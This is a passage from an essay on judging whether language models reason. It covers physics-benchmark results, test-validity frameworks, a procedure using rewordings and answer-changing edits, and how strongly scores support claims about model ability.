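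Someone who uses "pattern matching" in the broad sense is harder to answer. Leech and colleagues report a view that the zeta proof contains little that is original, and the proof's own text describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The model may have recognized that the problem resembled others at a very abstract level and combined techniques it had learned. Mathematicians often work this way too. If that counts as pattern matching, pattern matching can produce new and correct proofs, and calling a model a pattern matcher doesn't imply that it can't reason.

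The Arizona State study's conclusion faces the same dilemma. If models can't reason outside their training distribution, the open conjectures must lie inside it. But a distribution broad enough to include proofs that nobody had written doesn't limit models much.

### Unpublished physics problems

The proofs came from a model the public couldn't use, on problems where OpenAI reported the successes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that anyone can use on a fixed set of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. These agents are language models that can run programs and, in one of the two conditions, search the web. Specialists supplied the problems, whose answers had not been published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

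| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many of the problems are adapted from published calculations, with some parameters changed so that the old answer doesn't reveal the new one. These adaptations resemble structure-preserving changes, but they are at research level and often require new equations as well as new numbers. One problem concerns a black string, a relative of a black hole, in a four-dimensional spacetime, while the published paper used five dimensions. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

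Memory clearly helped, since most models did about as well without web search even though many problems depend on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of that literature. But having a formula wasn't enough. With web search, Gemini and GLM took formulas from the five-dimensional paper, used them unchanged in four dimensions, and got wrong answers. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, using the starting values from a related paper instead of those in the prompt. Astra solved both problems. The other models' errors resemble the answers of models that repeat a familiar riddle's solution after the riddle has been edited.

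Some of Astra's answers looked wrong at first because they differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own work, and their corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. In these cases the model can't have copied the experts' answers. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks for every problem, since some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions, but leaks are an unlikely explanation for 49 correct answers.

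The prompts even contained irrelevant information. Chandra and colleagues specified values for physical quantities to get numerical answers that a program could check, but the solution didn't need all of those values. Astra's score shows that such details don't generally prevent it from solving technical problems. However, the experiment had no version without them, so it doesn't measure how much they lowered the weaker models' scores.

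It also does not measure sensitivity to wording, because each agent attempted each problem once in each condition, with the same wording. Astra might have solved 49 problems in any reasonable wording, or it might have failed several others after a paraphrase. Selection makes this uncertainty greater for the mathematical proofs, because OpenAI's model needed only one successful attempt to settle a conjecture, while a person who asks a chatbot an everyday question usually relies on the first answer.

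Success on hard problems also doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. A physics problem states its assumptions in technical terms, and the agent has hours to work on it and programs to check its calculations. The stew question takes a few seconds to read, and its answer depends on what the reader assumes about Ali's kitchen. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost all of the original riddles in Fascendini and colleagues' study but fewer than a third of the edited ones. We can't tell from the physics scores whether Astra or Opus 5.5 would make the same mistakes under those conditions.

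Researchers could test directly whether ability at this level is stable under rewording. The mathematical proofs are hard to use for this because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results in its first release, but the physics problems are public and have numerical answers. Running Astra on all 50 with web search cost about $116, so testing several careful paraphrases of each would cost a few hundred dollars.

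## Which claims the test results support

If Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems but only 44 after someone reworded them, a reader might conclude that it is slightly less reliable with unfamiliar wording. To conclude that it had never really worked out the original answers, the reader would have to assume much more.

### The assumptions between a score and a claim

Specialists in educational testing have a method for making such assumptions explicit. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats the interpretation of a score as an argument, a network of inferences and assumptions leading from what test takers did to a conclusion about them. He judges the argument by whether it is complete and coherent and whether its assumptions are plausible. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback*, a study of cardiology trainees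 assessed on a heart-scan simulator, lists four inferences. A hospital that used such scores to decide who may examine patients would be assuming that the raters marked each scan correctly (scoring), that another rater or case would have produced a similar mark (generalization), that skill on the simulator carries over to patients (extrapolation), and that decisions based on the scores do more good than harm (implications).

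Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this method to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. In their notation,

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*,

which means that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. They borrow Kane's comparison of the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one weak span can bring down the whole argument. For a test with reworded arithmetic problems, the spans might look like this.

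| From | To | Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded score | The number of correct answers | The scoring program recognizes every correct answer | People check a sample by hand |
| Correct answers on this test | Performance on similar problems and wordings | The test is large and varied, and the model didn't train on it | Several wordings, new problems, estimates of error |
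| Performance on similar problems | Performance on other arithmetic tasks | Both draw on the same ability | Scores on the different tasks rise and fall together |
| Performance on many tasks | Reasoning | No other explanation fits the scores as well | Answer-changing edits, interventions inside the model |

Studies of prompt sensitivity often skip to the claim in the last row. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions that GPT-4o had paraphrased, and on versions that described an important person or thing instead of naming it. The paper states that a "purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop". That would be true only if GPT-4o never introduced errors into the questions and models that reason never made mistakes. Questions that replace a name with a description also require extra knowledge. For example, a student might know a fact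 about Marie Curie but not recognize her as the scientist who named polonium.

Missing assumptions are common in benchmark research. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

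Researchers need more evidence for a claim the further it goes beyond what they measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. To claim that a model can answer such questions accurately, researchers mainly have to show that the test covers the subjects well and that the results hold in other settings. To claim that the model has a general ability to reason, they also have to show that its GPQA score agrees with other measures of reasoning and doesn't merely reflect specialist knowledge or memory.

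Kane's method doesn't define reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this a serious gap and prefers an older approach, in which a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other abilities. One theory of human abilities, for example, predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. If models' scores don't show this pattern, either the tests or the theory may be wrong, and the scores alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. Researchers could combine the two approaches by taking predictions from a theory of reasoning and using Kane's method to check each step from the scores to the theory.

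### A procedure for testing

These steps put the method into practice.

1. State the claim and its range. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from a broad concept straight to a test. "This model can't reason" is too vague to test. "On grade-school word problems in English, this model's answers depend on the quantities and not on the names" is specific enough. The claim should also include the model version, the prompt and whether the model could reason at length. Without such conditions, *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about one test configuration.

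2. Write some versions that should change the answer and some that shouldn't. For each answer-changing edit, record the original answer as well, to check for recitation. Leave out changes whose effect is unclear. In one programming problem, Ismailov and Asanova replaced "characters" with technical terms such as "phonemes", and all six models still wrote the usual program. The models may have ignored the change or sensibly interpreted a strange request, so the result can't count for or against them.

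3. Have people screen the versions. They should solve each version without seeing the original, then judge whether the two have the same meaning. An irrelevant addition can stay in the test even if it tempts people, provided that those who check their work agree on the answer. If careful people still disagree, the text is ambiguous.

4. Fix the scoring before looking at the results. Bean and colleagues suggest that GSM8K could accept a mathematical expression as the answer and have a program evaluate it. An arithmetic slip would then not count as a failure to find the right steps.

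5. Run every version several times and model the variance. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each question, two runs of the very same prompt will get different marks on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the questions. A researcher who ran the original and the reworded version once each could easily mistake this for sensitivity to wording.

6. Test people under matched conditions. They need the same text and instructions as the model, the same scoring, and a similar chance to reread the problem and write out their steps. Their results help to estimate the likelihood ratio.

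This test is demanding because it includes edits that change the correct answer. Sühr and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's view that good theories should be "subjected to grave danger", meaning tested in ways they would probably fail if they were false. Rewordings alone are a weak test of the claim that a model reasons, because a model can also pass by memory.

Researchers may have to narrow their original claim after seeing the evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the collection with new photographs, models performed about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores therefore supported claims about which models were better, but not about how accurate they would be on other photographs.

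### Holding and changing an answer

The two kinds of version give four possible results for a problem that the model solved in its original form.

| | Gives the new answer after an answer-changing edit | Repeats the old answer after an answer-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its answer after a rewording | Its answers follow the structure of the problem | Its answers are stable but ignore a detail that matters |
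| Changes its answer after a rewording | Its answers follow the structure, but wording also affects them | Its answers depend more on the surface of the text than on its structure |

Each of these claims applies only to problems like those in the test, and other explanations could also fit the results. A model in the top left cell may have trained on similar edits or learned a pattern that works only for this kind of problem. Researchers can test both possibilities with a new, unpublished kind of edit.

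In the top right cell, the model may be reciting a stored answer, but it may also have overlooked the edit or taken it for a typing error. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found a related ambiguity with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. After parts of the puzzles were deleted, three leading models sometimes gave answers that could not have come from the remaining text. The models might have memorized the published solutions, or guessed from their knowledge of widely used languages. The paper suggests testing these explanations with newly written puzzles in extinct languages.

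*MemoReason* (2026) found a milder form of the top right pattern. It replaced the people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models to reason about the text. When the replacement changed the correct answer, all nine did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, only three did, and the largest drop was 6 points. One would expect this if the models drew partly on memory, because a remembered answer does less harm when it is still correct.

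Results in the bottom left cell are the weakest evidence about reasoning. A system that works out its answers can still land there because of faulty paraphrases, scoring errors, chance or broken tokens. People also land there when an irrelevant noun changes their answer to one question but they correctly notice a change of meaning in another.

The bottom right cell is the hardest to reconcile with reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes it as the expected pattern for a model that relies on memory. Such a model would keep its answer after a small change of meaning and might fail after a paraphrase. The main alternative explanation is poor reading, because a model that misunderstands the text may miss an important word and also misread an unfamiliar one. Researchers could check this by giving the model the same problem as arithmetic.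 If it can solve 3 × 12 + 6 but not the word problem, it is failing to translate the words into arithmetic.

A model will usually have some problems in every cell, so researchers should report the number in each cell rather than assign the whole model to a single type.

### Two invented models

In a hypothetical test, two models receive the same 100 problems in three versions: the original, a rewording that people have checked, and one edited to change the answer.

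| Model | Originals | Rewordings | Answer-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 84% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 78% | 76% |

Model A loses 50 points after the edits, and model B loses 4. Most people who saw only the first two columns would prefer A, because it scores higher in both. Rewording lowers A's score by 6 points and B's by 2, but with 100 problems, chance could easily explain a difference that small.

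The results are stronger evidence for B than for A of reasoning that follows the structure of a problem, because such reasoning has to succeed on both the reworded and the edited version. A solved 40 edited problems, so it solved both versions of at most 40. B failed 22 rewordings and 24 edits, which affect at most 46 of the 100 problems, so it solved both versions of at least 54.

The edits may have made the problems harder, but B's small drop in accuracy suggests they weren't harder for every solver. A's wrong answers would be more informative. If A gave the original answer to 55 of the 60 edited problems it missed, it was probably reciting memorized answers or assuming the edits were mistakes.

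The evidence that B reasons is still limited. B might have trained on edited problems like these, in which case its score would fall on new ones. Its failures on 20 of the originals don't show that it reasons worse than A, because B may be weaker at arithmetic and A may have memorized some of the answers.

The test shows that A's 90 percent score is a poor guide to how it will do when a familiar-looking problem has a different answer. It doesn't show that A is unable to reason. A solved 40 of the edited problems, perhaps by working them out.

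### From "unreliable" to "lacks the ability"

The claims that people make after such tests differ greatly in strength. This table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model is unreliable under this prompt | Repeated runs and sound scoring |
| This kind of change affects its answers | Many screened versions, and more variation than repeated runs of the same prompt produce |
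| Its score overstates how well it solves new problems | Equally difficult problems that the model can't have seen |
| It matches patterns on these problems | Answers that follow the surface of the text, plus tests for misreading and suspected typing errors |
| It reasons less reliably than people | Matched conditions, and evidence that the test measures the same ability in people and models |
| It lacks the ability to reason | Failure under every reasonable prompt and setting, and no sign inside the model of a method that works |

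People can easily move from a narrow claim to a broader one further down this table without noticing. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) gives an example in which the results were favourable. The developers of the Qwen models summarized scores on eight coding-related tasks as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks", although five of the eight were the same kind of task, fixing reported problems in existing software. Similarly, someone might find that changing the numbers in math problems lowers a model's score, describe this as a weakness in mathematics, and then claim that the model can't reason.

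A model's written steps can mislead readers about whether it is pattern matching. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends evaluating the process as well as the answer, because memory or comprehension alone can produce a correct answer. But when Ismailov and Asanova changed the terms in programming problems or hid the function's name, the models' explanations often changed considerably, and in more than half of the cases with a large change, the program still passed the original tests. A new explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has used a new method.

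The last claim is much harder to support than its opposite, which one proof of an open problem may be enough to support. *Frontier Lag* cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks for AI agents, the method used to draw out a model's abilities affected the results much more than the model's version did. A failure under one prompt, with reasoning switched off, is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do under better conditions.

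Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar inference in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The models could use only what the survey had recorded. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families learned, for example, that one girl with unexpectedly good grades had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had missed. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor, not the broader claim that such outcomes can't be predicted.

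By the same standard, if a model fails every prompt in a study, the result shows only that those prompts don't produce the right answers. To claim more, researchers need evidence about what happens inside the model. Lin requires interventions, such as removing or replacing parts of a model's activity, for claims that a model works like a human mind, but not for descriptions of its behaviour. The claim that a model has no general method for solving a problem is also about its internal workings, so it seems reasonable to ask for similar evidence.

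### Whether users need to know

People who use a model for work may not care how it gets its answers. *CAPE* (2025) proposes replacing general scores with tests of whether a model meets a user's specific requirements. Salaudeen and colleagues describe a related view from educational testing, that a score is valid for a purpose if it leads to good decisions. If results on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicted results in college linear algebra, people could use them for that prediction without agreeing on whether either test measures reasoning.

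This objection is right when users know what their questions will be like. Suppose that a share *q* of a user's questions are familiar problems with an unfamiliar answer, like the edited ones above, and the rest are like the rewordings. The expected scores of the two invented models, in percent, are

model A: 84 − 44*q*,  model B: 78 − 2*q*.

These are equal when *q* is 1/7, or about 14 percent. A user should choose A if their share of edited problems is lower than that and B if it is higher, and can do so without deciding which model reasons.

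But users often don't know *q*, and it can change. An accountant might ask the same kinds of tax question for years and find A more accurate, until a new law changes some of the answers. The accountant couldn't anticipate A's mistakes from its record, but could from evidence that it tends to repeat familiar answers. The mistakes would also be hard to notice, because each answer would have been correct under the old law.

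The accountant could sensibly test A on questions about changes in the law before relying on it. That test would use answer-changing edits, so the accountant would collect the same evidence as a researcher who studies reasoning. If someone has tested a model's reliability on every kind of question it will receive, the word "reasoning" adds nothing to the decision about whether to rely on it. The word becomes useful when people have to predict how the model will handle questions that nobody has thought to test.

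Regulators often have to make such predictions. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A regulator can't test a general-purpose model on every task people will use it for, so it has to rely on some claim about how far the measured performance extends to untested tasks.
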